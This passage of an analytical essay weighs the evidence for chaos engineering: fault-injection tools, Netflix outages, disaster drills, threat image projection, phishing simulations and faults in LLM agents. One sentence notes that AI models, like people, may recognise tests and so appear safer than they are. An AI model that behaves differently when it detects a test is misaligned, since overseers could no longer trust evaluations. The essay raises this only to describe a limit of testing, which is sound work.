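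LDFI also has to repeat a request under different faults, which was difficult because repeating a real customer's request could change stored data. The team therefore treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of each other. The tool had to choose the faults as each request arrived, before the services had handled it, so it had to predict which services the request would use. According to InfoQ, the version presented in March 2016 based this prediction on the data that the request asked for. The paper published that October describes a classifier, a program trained on past traces to make the prediction.

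The main test was on App Boot, the request that loads the first list of videos when someone opens Netflix. It involves about 100 services. In one experiment the tool failed a cache that held the finished list, and the app still started because the API called a group of other services to rebuild the list. From then on, whenever the tool failed that cache, it also failed at least one service in the group.

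LDFI ran out of combinations to try after just under 200 experiments. Alvaro and Andrus reported six critical bugs in their March talk, and InfoQ adds that Netflix fixed them. The October paper and *Monkeys in Lab Coats II*, a later version of the talk, both give 11 for the same request, so six appears to be an early count.

Comparing 200 experiments with 2^100 overstates the savings, because nobody would try every combination. A fairer comparison is with the 100 experiments needed to fail each service once. Those would have missed several of the 11 bugs because they appeared only when faults were combined. Testing every pair of services would have taken 4,950 experiments. The case study did not include a random search of the same size, so we don't know how many of the bugs random search would have found.

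LDFI also assumes that a request that has survived a set of faults once will always survive them. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that this ignores timing. A fallback that answers just inside its time limit today may answer too late tomorrow, but LDFI will already have ruled out that experiment. They suggest modelling the backups with probabilities instead.

### Copying errors seen in production

LDFI identifies where to inject faults, but engineers must also decide what kind to inject. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls*, Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2020) propose copying errors that already happen in the live system. They studied system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Linux has more than 300 system calls and over 100 error codes, which makes at least 30,000 pairs, many of which never occur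 in real life.

Their tool, Phoebe, first watches a program and records which calls fail, with which error codes and how often. It then injects the same errors at a higher rate, which depends on the pattern it saw:

- If an error is rare, Phoebe injects it at a fixed low rate, 5% of calls in these tests.
- If the error rate fluctuates, Phoebe holds it at roughly the highest level observed.
- If the error is common and steady, Phoebe multiplies the highest rate by 1.2.

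The researchers tried this on HedWig, an email server, and compared it with injecting random error codes into half of all calls. The clearest difference was in futex, a call that parts of a program use to wait for one another. About 49% of HedWig's futex calls timed out in normal use, with no visible harm. When Phoebe raised this to 59%, the server crashed in 14% of the checks. Random error codes in the same call had no visible effect, so an engineer relying on them would have concluded that HedWig was safe. Realistic futex errors also crashed TTorrent, a program for downloading files, in at least 95% of runs, while random ones never crashed it.

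Random error codes also stalled every TTorrent download when injected into one call that had tolerated its usual error. Zhang and colleagues count such results as false alarms, since developers would spend time on errors that are unlikely to happen. This is reasonable if the observation period was long enough, but Phoebe monitored HedWig for only 24 hours and TTorrent for six. An error that happens once a month would probably not appear in either period but could still cause an outage.

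"Realistic" here also refers to the kind of error, not its frequency. One futex error occurred 126 times in a day, among about 150 million calls, but Phoebe injected it into 5% of calls. HedWig crashed in a third of the checks, but it may never encounter that error so often. The comparison with random injection changed both the error codes and the rates, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of realistic codes. It also covered only two programs, both in Java.

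Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) also start from production, but from a single known failure. Their tool, Anduril, searches for which fault to inject, and when, to reproduce that failure so that engineers can debug it.

Alvaro and Tymon consider trying to imitate every kind of fault a distraction. Any fault in a service looks like an error, a corrupted answer or a delay to the program that calls it. They conjecture that programmers can test for errors and corrupted answers with unit tests, which check one piece of code on its own, and that injecting only delays between services would expose most of the remaining bugs. The HedWig results count somewhat against this because the exact error code mattered there, although those errors came from the operating system, not another service. Unit tests also catch only the corrupted answers that a programmer has thought of.

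### Letting a language model choose

ChaosEater, a system from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, uses a language model to do the whole job. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) describe the system in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*. They built it for Kubernetes, widely used software that runs services on a group of machines according to configuration files.

The model reads the configuration files and notes possible weaknesses. It chooses measurements of the system's steady state, such as the number of running copies of a service, and writes short programs to check them. It then proposes a plausible event, such as a Black Friday sale or a cyberattack, and translates it into faults that an existing tool, Chaos Mesh, can inject. After the experiment, these programs determine whether the system passed, so the verdict doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the results.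 If a check fails, the model looks for the cause, edits the configuration and repeats the experiment.

The researchers tested ChaosEater on two systems in which they had planted a weakness, running it five times on each with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Nginx, a small web server | Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 2 | 29 |
| Planted weakness | The server never restarts after a crash | Only one copy of the front end, and two of the other services |
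| Runs that fixed it | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Cost of one run | $0.21 | $0.84 |
| Time for one run | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |

In the remaining Sock Shop run, the system passed the experiment that the model had designed, so ChaosEater changed nothing and the weakness stayed. Kikuta and colleagues rightly consider this a valid experiment, but it also shows how a poorly chosen fault or measurement can produce a reassuring result.

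Two outside engineers and three language models rated one run on each system, and all gave every stage a positive score. The researchers did not measure how long an engineer would take to do the same work, though it would almost certainly cost more than a dollar. Both planted weaknesses were also easy to find because they are visible in the configuration files, which the model checks for problems before any experiment begins. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the model can find a weakness that only an experiment would reveal.

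In *ChaosEater*, a longer account of the work, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) report that ChaosEater fails to find new hidden problems within a single cycle when the system being tested is already fairly resilient. They rate it as no better than human engineers at this, and possibly worse. The outside reviewers wanted more complex sequences of faults, including some where one fault indirectly affects several services. ChaosEater can change only Kubernetes configuration files, not the services' own code, and for safety it runs only in development environments.

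The tests used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so a system built on a current model might well find harder problems, but it would still have to choose from the faults that Chaos Mesh can inject.

### Faults nobody has modelled

Each of these methods works from a list of possible faults and can't find a weakness to a fault that is missing from the list. Chaos Monkey's list has one entry. Monocle's list has errors and two lengths of delay, so Netflix's experiments missed the incident in which a service's machines disappeared from the directory. Phoebe can add to its list, but only after an error has happened.

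*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* shows how much the list of faults matters, using a well-known method for sending a message to a group of computers. Each computer forwards the message to all the others the first time it receives it, so the message can still spread if the sender crashes halfway through. The method is provably correct as long as computers fail only by crashing. But no computer sends the same message to the same place twice, so a message lost on the network may never arrive. Molly would have certified the method as safe if the list had contained only crashes, but it found a way to defeat the method immediately once the list included lost messages.

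Omitting wrong answers is especially awkward because they can also distort LDFI's choice of faults. When the bookmarks service returns the wrong minute, the film still starts, so LDFI would record the wrong answer as one of the ways the system can succeed.

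## Does chaos engineering make services more reliable?

Chaos engineering probably makes services more reliable, but nobody can say by how much. There appears to be no published controlled comparison between teams that use the method and teams that don't. Most of the direct evidence comes from companies describing their own successes. In each of the two best-known cases, both from Netflix, a real fault resembled something the engineers had practised.

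### The forced reboots of September 2014

On 25 September 2014, AWS told its customers that it had to restart about 10% of its servers to install an urgent security update. Some of those servers ran Netflix's Cassandra database, which is spread across many machines. Losing a database server is harder to handle than losing most others, because its replacement must first copy the missing data from other machines. Netflix had started running Chaos Monkey on Cassandra the year before, after writing software that detects a failed database server and replaces it.

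One weekend, AWS rebooted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 production Cassandra servers, and 22 did not come back (Netflix, 2014). Recovery software replaced all 22 with little human help, and Netflix had no downtime that weekend. The two Netflix engineering managers who reported this believed that things would have gone very differently without Chaos Monkey.

They have a reasonable case for the recovery software. At first it raised false alarms and needed a lot of help from staff, and the engineers fixed most of this over several months of exercises. But other things also protected Netflix. Bruce Wong, one of the two managers, told InfoQ that the company kept three copies of all its data. The reboots were also spread over a few days. Netflix had practised losing a third of its machines at once but never a tenth of them one by one, and Wong called the two "apples and oranges". The staff had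 several days' warning, rebooted one database server in advance as a test, and stayed on high alert all weekend. Even if the software had failed, the staff might have replaced 22 servers by hand before any customer noticed.

### The Amazon outage of September 2015

A year later Netflix faced an outage that more closely resembled its drills. On Sunday 20 September 2015, DynamoDB, an AWS database service, began to fail in the Northern Virginia region, and more than 20 other AWS services that depended on it failed too. Some large websites were intermittently unavailable for six to eight hours. Netflix moved its traffic to another region, as it had practised in its Chaos Kong exercises. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), published that week, credits the exercises with exposing weaknesses early enough to fix them.

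Netflix did not avoid the outage entirely. In its own post, it acknowledged a "brief availability blip" but didn't say how long it lasted. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) puts the downtime at just a few minutes. *AWS outage* (Heath, 2015) and *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) both list Netflix among the services whose users reported problems.

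Netflix could move its traffic only because it already kept a full copy of its data in more than one region. Adrian Cockcroft, a former Netflix architect whom Heath quotes, estimated that this added about 25% to costs and called it an insurance policy. A company without the second copy could have run drills every week and still gone down. Judging the drills would require a comparison with companies that had the copy but ran no drills, which a single outage at one company can't provide.

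Netflix also had a serious outage in 2012, after it built Chaos Gorilla to practise for the loss of an availability zone. In an analysis quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), the company said it had found a rare bug in the software that distributes requests among servers. The software kept unhealthy servers on its list and continued to send them requests, which went unanswered. If 2015 counts as evidence for the drills, this outage is evidence of their limits.

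### Repeating an experiment after a repair

Better evidence comes from experiments that engineers repeat after fixing a weakness. Netflix describes one on Subscriber, a service that handles logins and some account management. Engineers delayed messages between Subscriber and its main cache by 30 milliseconds, first for 20% of the traffic and then for 50%. They expected no significant effect on the number of videos started, but at 50% there was one. They identified several remedies, such as reducing the number of threads in a service that calls Subscriber, and later experiments confirmed that the system had become more resilient.

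Here the engineers had a control group and could test the same kind of fault before and after the repair, so they had good reason to think the repair worked. Netflix's later platform ChAP and lineage-driven fault injection also found real weaknesses. Such experiments can't measure how often the fault would have occurred on its own, which matters because fixing a weakness that would have caused an outage next month is much more useful than fixing one that would have caused trouble once in fifty years.

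Nora Jones, one of ChAP's builders, wrote in the summary of a 2018 talk that chaos engineering helps to build confidence in a system's ability to cope with failures, but isn't in itself a way of achieving resilience. An experiment that goes well changes nothing in the system, so reliability improves only if an experiment goes badly and somebody fixes the cause, or if engineers build better protections because they expect the experiment.

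### Why error handling matters

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), the source of the 92% figure that Netflix's engineers cite, is the best indirect evidence for the method. The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures in five widely used programs, including Cassandra, that store or process data on many machines. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of the failures by hand.

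The study classed 48 failures as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of these, the program had detected a non-fatal error but handled it wrongly. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

| What went wrong in the catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| An obvious mistake: the program ignored the error, shut everything down unnecessarily, or contained an unfinished handler | 35% |
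| A mistake specific to the program, which any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed | 23% |
| A more complex mistake in handling the error | 34% |
| A cause other than error handling | 8% |

In one case, the program that managed a cluster of 4,000 machines restarted, a rare event. The code for handling the restart contained a log message and the comment "TODO". Jobs hung, and the user who reported the problem had to log in to every machine to stop the leftover processes. An engineer who had deliberately restarted the manager at a quiet time would very likely have found the mistake.

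This is a good reason to run emergency code before an emergency, as fault injection does, but a weaker reason to do so in production. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures could be reproduced with three machines or fewer, and 77% with a unit test. They suggest that programmers start from each piece of error-handling code and work out a test that reaches it, which they think might be a better strategy than injecting faults at random. The developers of Hadoop, which includes two of the five programs, already had their own tool for injecting errors, but it had not caught these failures.

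The researchers also wrote a program called Aspirator, which checks code for the obvious mistakes without running it. It took less than 15 seconds per system and found 500 bugs and bad practices in nine systems. Of the 171 that the researchers reported, developers confirmed or fixed 143. Aspirator would have caught a third of the catastrophic failures in the four programs it could analyze. A team that runs chaos experiments before trying anything like this is spending a lot of effort to find bugs it could have found easily.

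Defenders of chaos engineering can reply that it is much easier to write a test for a bug after it has caused an outage. Most of the failures needed more than one event to set them off, usually in a particular order, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A live service goes through many such sequences without anyone having to think of them. But these failures are also hard to trigger by random injection, since a fault has to arrive at just the right point in a rare sequence.

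The study also can't show how often error handling fails, because errors that programs handled correctly never became failure reports. It examined individual programs, whereas many of the weaknesses Netflix found, such as mismatched timeouts, lie between services. The researchers did not compare teams that injected faults with teams that didn't.

Only 2 of the 40 Cassandra failures in the sample were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase, a similar database. Cassandra's developers also handled errors unusually carefully. Netflix's choice of database may therefore partly explain its quiet weekend during the 2014 reboots.

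### What the reviews found

Reviews of chaos engineering contain much more about how people practise it than about whether it works. Fossati and colleagues reviewed 50 practitioner sources, 32 of which came from the websites of companies with products to sell. The researchers wanted to know which ideas practitioners considered important, so they did not measure outages. By their classification, 47 of the sources discuss forming a hypothesis, but only 20 discuss checking it afterwards.

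Academic papers are not much more help. In a review of 96 sources, Owotogbe and colleagues found that the papers most often propose a new tool or technique, and that papers of this type typically lack a full empirical test. Researchers who do evaluate experiments usually measure response times, error rates, time to recover and the like while a fault is present. The reviewers call for studies of how organisations adopt the method and cope with its costs. In a later survey of GitHub, they found that three tools accounted for 69% of the projects using chaos engineering tools, but a tool's popularity isn't evidence that it makes services more reliable.

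Some academics were hostile to chaos engineering early on. Hochstein shows a comment from a reviewer who rejected a proposed workshop at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, in 2016. The reviewer objected that accepting the workshop would amount to endorsing chaos engineering.

With so few independent studies, selection bias is a serious problem. *Another Journey of Chaos Engineering (Stitch Fix)*, a talk on the website of the monitoring company Datadog, includes a typical success story. The speaker's team at the communications company Twilio held a GameDay in every sprint (a short, fixed period of work). It then launched the company's largest system, whose traffic grew fiftyfold in two weeks with "zero issues". But a team this careful probably prepared well in other ways too, and a team that held GameDays and had a disastrous launch would be less likely to give a talk about it.

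Netflix is a partial exception, since its engineers have published accounts of their outages, their emergency stops and the difficulty of getting colleagues to use ChAP. This makes their successes easier to believe, but we still don't know how typical those successes are.

### Do the benefits exceed the costs?

The main attempt to put a monetary value on the benefits also comes from Netflix. In *The Business Case for Chaos Engineering*, according to Cameron, the company's engineers argue that serious technology companies should adopt the practice. Fossati and colleagues report that the paper uses historical data to identify cases where chaos engineering could have brought a business tangible benefits. The engineers who had built the tools also had to judge which past outages chaos engineering could have prevented.

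The calculation itself is simple:

net benefit = hours of outage avoided × cost per hour − cost of the programme − harm done by experiments

In a 2024 survey that Fossati and colleagues cite, a quarter of respondents put the average cost of server downtime at between $301,000 and $400,000 an hour. Suppose a company loses $350,000 an hour and spends $1 million a year on engineers and computing for its experiments. If the experiments do no harm, the programme breaks even by preventing just under three hours of outage a year. A smaller company that loses $10,000 an hour would have to prevent 100 hours a year to cover the same spending, which is probably more downtime than it has.

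The smaller company could spend much less. Chaos Monkey is free, and Tseitlin wrote in ACM Queue that Netflix's tools were not as hard to build as they first appeared. Most companies would not need anything as elaborate as ChAP, which took Netflix years to build. Running the experiments still takes time, though. Owotogbe and colleagues list setting up test environments, collecting and storing measurements, and training staff among the costs, and report that teams often put the work off when they have deadlines.

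Harm from experiments is the hardest factor to estimate, because companies have little reason to publicise outages they caused themselves. Some cases are public, such as the payment experiment that left staff with six hours of repairs. Hochstein, who found only Chaos Monkey in use on joining Netflix, describes Latency Monkey as too dangerous. A careful team can plausibly keep the damage well below that of a real outage by using a small blast radius and an automatic stop, which is the usual defence of such experiments. Not every team is careful, though, since 27 of the sources in Owotogbe and colleagues' review warn about neglected safety mechanisms, such as an untested procedure for undoing an experiment.

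### What a fair comparison would need

Serious outages are rare, so it is difficult to measure how many hours of downtime chaos engineering prevents. Hochstein puts Netflix's availability at 99.95%, which would mean a little over four hours of failure in a year, and one long outage could double that. A company that adopts chaos engineering and then has a better year may have been lucky, or may have improved its software in other ways.

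A trial with many companies could overcome this. Suppose that similar companies have two serious outages a year on average, and that chaos engineering halves the number. If outages occur independently, a one-year trial would need about 24 companies using the method and 24 not using it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the method prevented only one outage in five, each group would need about 180 companies.

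The companies would also have to be assigned to the groups at random, because those that volunteer for chaos engineering tend to have the staff, monitoring and spare servers to do it, and would probably have fewer outages anyway. Netflix let teams opt out of Chaos Monkey, so in principle it could have compared their outages with other teams', but the teams that opted out may have been the ones that already knew their services would break.

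## What happens when faults are injected into human work?

People are learned components too, since their behaviour comes more from training and experience than from written rules. Their performance varies from day to day, and their failures are often silent. For example, an airport screener who overlooks a gun sends the bag on as usual. Organisations have injected faults into human work for decades. Researchers have tested one such practice, sending simulated phishing emails, with the kind of randomised trial that chaos engineering lacks.

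### Disaster drills at Amazon and Google

Jesse Robbins counted people, culture and procedures as part of the system that GameDay tested at Amazon, according to USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on one of his talks. Staff usually had a few months' notice of an exercise but didn't know which data centre would lose power, or exactly when. In a 2012 discussion in Communications of the ACM, Robbins described adding a fictional fire to one exercise. He worked out the firefighters' response to the minute, and he and his colleagues phoned the operations staff with updates, posing as workers at the site. Robbins wanted drills to feel real so that they would expose the unofficial machines some administrators kept back for emergencies.

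Google's drills ran day and night for three or four days. One of the first, in 2007, simulated a zombie invasion of a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, told Claburn (*Google Vs. Zombies*, 2013) that this was more a people problem than a machine problem because zombies go after people.

Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes a later drill that simulated an earthquake. The organisers took down a data centre near Google's headquarters in California. Some teams moved their services to the computers on their desks, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

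The drills also exposed weaknesses that a test of servers alone would have missed:

- A system for approving internal requests moved successfully to another site, but all the important approvers were at headquarters and out of reach. They were also the only people who could appoint replacements.
- In the first drill, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organisers learned that the call could hold only 40.
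- During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed diesel for the generators but didn't know where to find the procedure for emergency spending. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

An engineer who judges a drill by the output of the whole system, as the *Principles of Chaos Engineering* recommends, might call the diesel episode a success. The staff didn't follow the procedure, but the generators would have kept running.

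Most of these weaknesses were in documents, equipment and chains of command, and could be fixed. Krishnan said in the 2012 discussion that Google resolved 80% to 85% of the issues from each exercise, and that staff could by then easily handle some faults that had caused serious trouble two or three years earlier. The drills also caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Departments that had looked for someone to blame after earlier outages were more reluctant to take part than those that had looked for causes.

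### Allspaw's doubt

John Allspaw of Etsy doubted that such exercises taught people to handle a real emergency. In *Training Organizational Resilience in Escalating Situations*, a 2011 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, he argued that GameDays mostly test machinery, under controlled conditions and with a fairly narrow range of faults. They don't reproduce the mental load of a real outage, in which engineers have to work out which symptoms matter while the situation gets worse. In *Fault Injection in Production*, he added that companies should study real incidents to learn how their teams cope with time pressure.

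Allspaw thought a better drill might be possible, and quoted advice from researchers who study emergencies. They suggest making a problem look familiar at first, then letting it develop differently while giving only weak clues, to see whether the team sticks to its first diagnosis. Organisers can also send so many new warnings that people may keep dropping one explanation for the next, or include problems that nobody can solve without stepping outside their usual role.

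Google's exercises partly address this criticism. Krishnan reported clear signs of exhaustion by the third day, and the organisers considered this part of the test, because staff in a real disaster may have nobody to hand over to. But Google also tried to label its alerts as part of a drill, so that nobody would neglect a real problem for a simulated one. This went wrong once, when the organisers shut down a building that housed the paging system. When the system came back, thousands of alerts arrived together, and engineers couldn't tell which were real.

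Neither Robbins nor Krishnan gives figures showing whether teams that had practised restored service faster in real outages. The drills clearly found faults in procedures, but the evidence that they improved anyone's judgement under pressure is anecdotal.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work can't show how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), in which software adds a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It takes a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb, chooses a position, and adjusts the colour and brightness to match the rest of the picture. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was fictional. The system records each response and calculates a hit rate:

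hit rate = projected threats detected ÷ projected threats shown

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of bags. Under EU rules, if a screener's detection rate falls below a minimum, many airports must give the screener remedial training and a test to pass before returning to work.

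A score based on a few images can be unfair. A screener who finds 88% of projected threats in the long run and sees 20 a month will, by chance alone, score 75% or less in about one month out of 12. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling more data and using a large, representative library of threats. Assessors also need to count false alarms, because a screener who stopped every bag would have a hit rate of 100%.

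The fictional threats must also look real. If screeners learn to spot bad editing, their hit rates will rise without making passengers any safer. For the 2022 study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible editing flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

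The researchers argue that TIP still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. The raters had also just spent an hour learning about editing flaws, so screeners at work may notice fewer. When the raters were asked whether an image looked artificial, before any questions about specific flaws, they said yes for only 14% of the images.

### Why people miss rare threats

TIP also changes how often screeners see a weapon, which affects how well they search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that reducing the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes similar results from a luggage-screening game, in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only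 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test whether searchers miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from harmless objects or because they want more evidence before saying yes. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say that one was present, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in reluctance, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

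The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback kept confirming how rare the targets were. TIP mostly gives feedback about images that contain a threat, so it may instead make threats seem more common.

Some evidence suggests that injecting faults into human work improves performance. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 experiment in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

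Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method much like TIP. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in a series of displays, only 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

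In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment, where 80% of the extra targets were one letter, helped explain this. The students tended to look first at objects that resembled the letter they had seen more often.

If airport screeners behave the same way, TIP makes them better at finding the kinds of weapon in its library but no better at finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Searching for letters on a plain background is very different from searching luggage, so the result may not apply to screeners. Chaos engineers' lists of faults have much the same limit as TIP's library.

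Inserting targets may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried several ways to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. At an airport, that would mean searching more innocent people's bags. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but false alarms were so rare in their experiments that they could easily have missed a small increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in breast screening, where cancers are also rare, inserting known cases did not improve detection over checking every scan twice.

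A test can also overstate how well people do at work, because they search differently when targets are common. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which participants missed 30% of cancers in clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. TIP reduces this problem by hiding its tests in everyday work, but screeners still see weapons more often than they would without it. Screeners with a hit rate of 88% under TIP would probably detect a smaller share of weapons if the airport switched it off.

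### Simulated phishing

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson on recognising phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large health system in California.

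The health system assigned employees at random to five groups of about 3,950. Each person received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups each got a different kind of lesson if they clicked. The lesson was either a page to read or a set of questions, and it was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The control group saw only an error page. The organisers used ten different emails and varied the order in which people received them.

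Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email made far more difference. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to holiday policy. Without a control group, an employer that sent the holiday email before training and the password email afterwards could mistake the drop in clicks for an effect of the training.

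Fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end, so someone who avoids one phishing email may still fall for a later one.

The effect was small partly because people saw a lesson only if they clicked, so most employees received no training in any given month. When people did see a lesson, they ended more than half of the sessions within 10 seconds and completed only 24% of them. The average of 1.7 points therefore measures what the employer got from the programme, not what a lesson does for someone who studies it.

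People who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had received one but not completed it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who completed the pages that had no questions showed no such advantage, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Earlier studies disagree about whether phishing training works. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month randomised experiment by Lain and colleagues, with 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained staff clicked more often than the control group. The training there was also a page of text, with an optional exercise. At UC San Diego Health, each extra text-based lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This is only weak support for the earlier result, because only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons.

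A smaller randomised experiment by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. Siadati and colleagues concluded from eight months of results at a company with 19,000 employees that training helped, but they had no randomised control group and estimated the effect with a statistical model. The randomised experiments deserve more weight, and they suggest that this kind of training helps only slightly at best.

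The experiment at UC San Diego Health was limited to one employer and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. Ho and colleagues also didn't study whether training led staff to report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect coworkers even if just as many people clicked.

### Measuring a weakness and curing it

TIP and simulated phishing can measure silent failures because the right answer is known in advance. The software records where it put the fake gun, and the security team knows which email is fake. GameDay organisers know which fault they caused, but they may have to argue afterwards about what the staff should have done.

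A test with a known answer is of limited use if the subject recognises it as a test, which can also happen with AI models. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that their employer sent simulated phishing emails, but not when. Someone who had learned to recognise the simulations would have appeared well protected, even if they could not recognise a real attack.

Human weaknesses are also much easier to find than to remove. Google could buy a bigger conference line after one drill and test it in the next, but eight months of phishing simulations measured the staff's weakness precisely and barely changed it. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers would probably do better to spend their money on technical protections, such as a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website. This gives employees who click on a phishing link some protection even if they don't notice that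 the site is fake.

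## Which assumptions fail when the component is a learned model?

Chaos experiments on servers rest on assumptions that engineers rarely have to state, because they are close enough to true. Several of these assumptions fail for people. For example, a screener who misses a gun gives no signal of the miss, and staff who recognise a fake phishing email no longer show how staff treat real ones. Some of the same assumptions fail for language models, though few fail completely.

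| Assumption | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| Engineers can switch a fault on and off | Holds for faults around the model, fails for its own mistakes |
| A broken part gives a signal | Holds for crashes, fails for most wrong answers |
| Copies fail independently | Holds for crashes, fails for mistakes |
| A retry or fallback helps | Weakens |
| Somebody has specified the correct output | Weakens, and fails for many open-ended tasks |
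| The component does not react to being tested | Weakens |

### Switching a fault on and off

Netflix's ChAP could make calls to the bookmarks service fail for 1% of viewers and then end the failures, while the service itself stayed healthy. Engineers can do the same with the systems around a model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can delay, drop or alter the tools' replies. The program works with agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and a single setting turns it on or off.

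Engineers can't switch the model's own mistakes on and off in this way. When an agent books a flight for the 21st instead of the 12th, usually no part is broken. The same weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and sampling method produced the mistake and the correct bookings before it. An engineer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but this imitates only the result of a mistake, not its cause.

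Variation also makes it harder to see what an injected fault did. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, with and without faults in their tools. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If a run with a fault ends differently from a run without one, the fault may not be the cause. Engineers therefore need repeated runs and statistics that account for this variation.

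### Signals from a broken part

A model server that crashes gives the same signals as any other server, but a model that answers wrongly usually gives none. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open-source multi-agent applications and found 61 behavioural failures and only five crashes. The existing testing tools used for comparison found between two and six crashes and no behavioural failures.

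The component that receives a wrong answer may not detect it either. Kraishan's agents treated a tool's reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected the injected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs without one. Some of those reports were justified, since the test tools also produce genuine errors. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and stronger ones may detect more.

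Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a similar pattern in messages between agents. A message that has lost a part can still look complete, and 76.2% of the task failures after such a loss were silent. A missing message tends to stop the work, and only 2.3% of the failures were silent when the request for work never arrived.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Failures in a system with a learned model don't always divide neatly into infrastructural ones, which chaos engineers know how to handle, and behavioural ones, which come from the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in ordinary infrastructure that users noticed because the company's Claude models were giving worse answers.

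The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

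The second came from a wrong setting on 25 August. The software sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third involved the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips. To choose the next word, the software first finds the most probable candidates. A compiler bug sometimes made this step return completely wrong ones, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An older workaround had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

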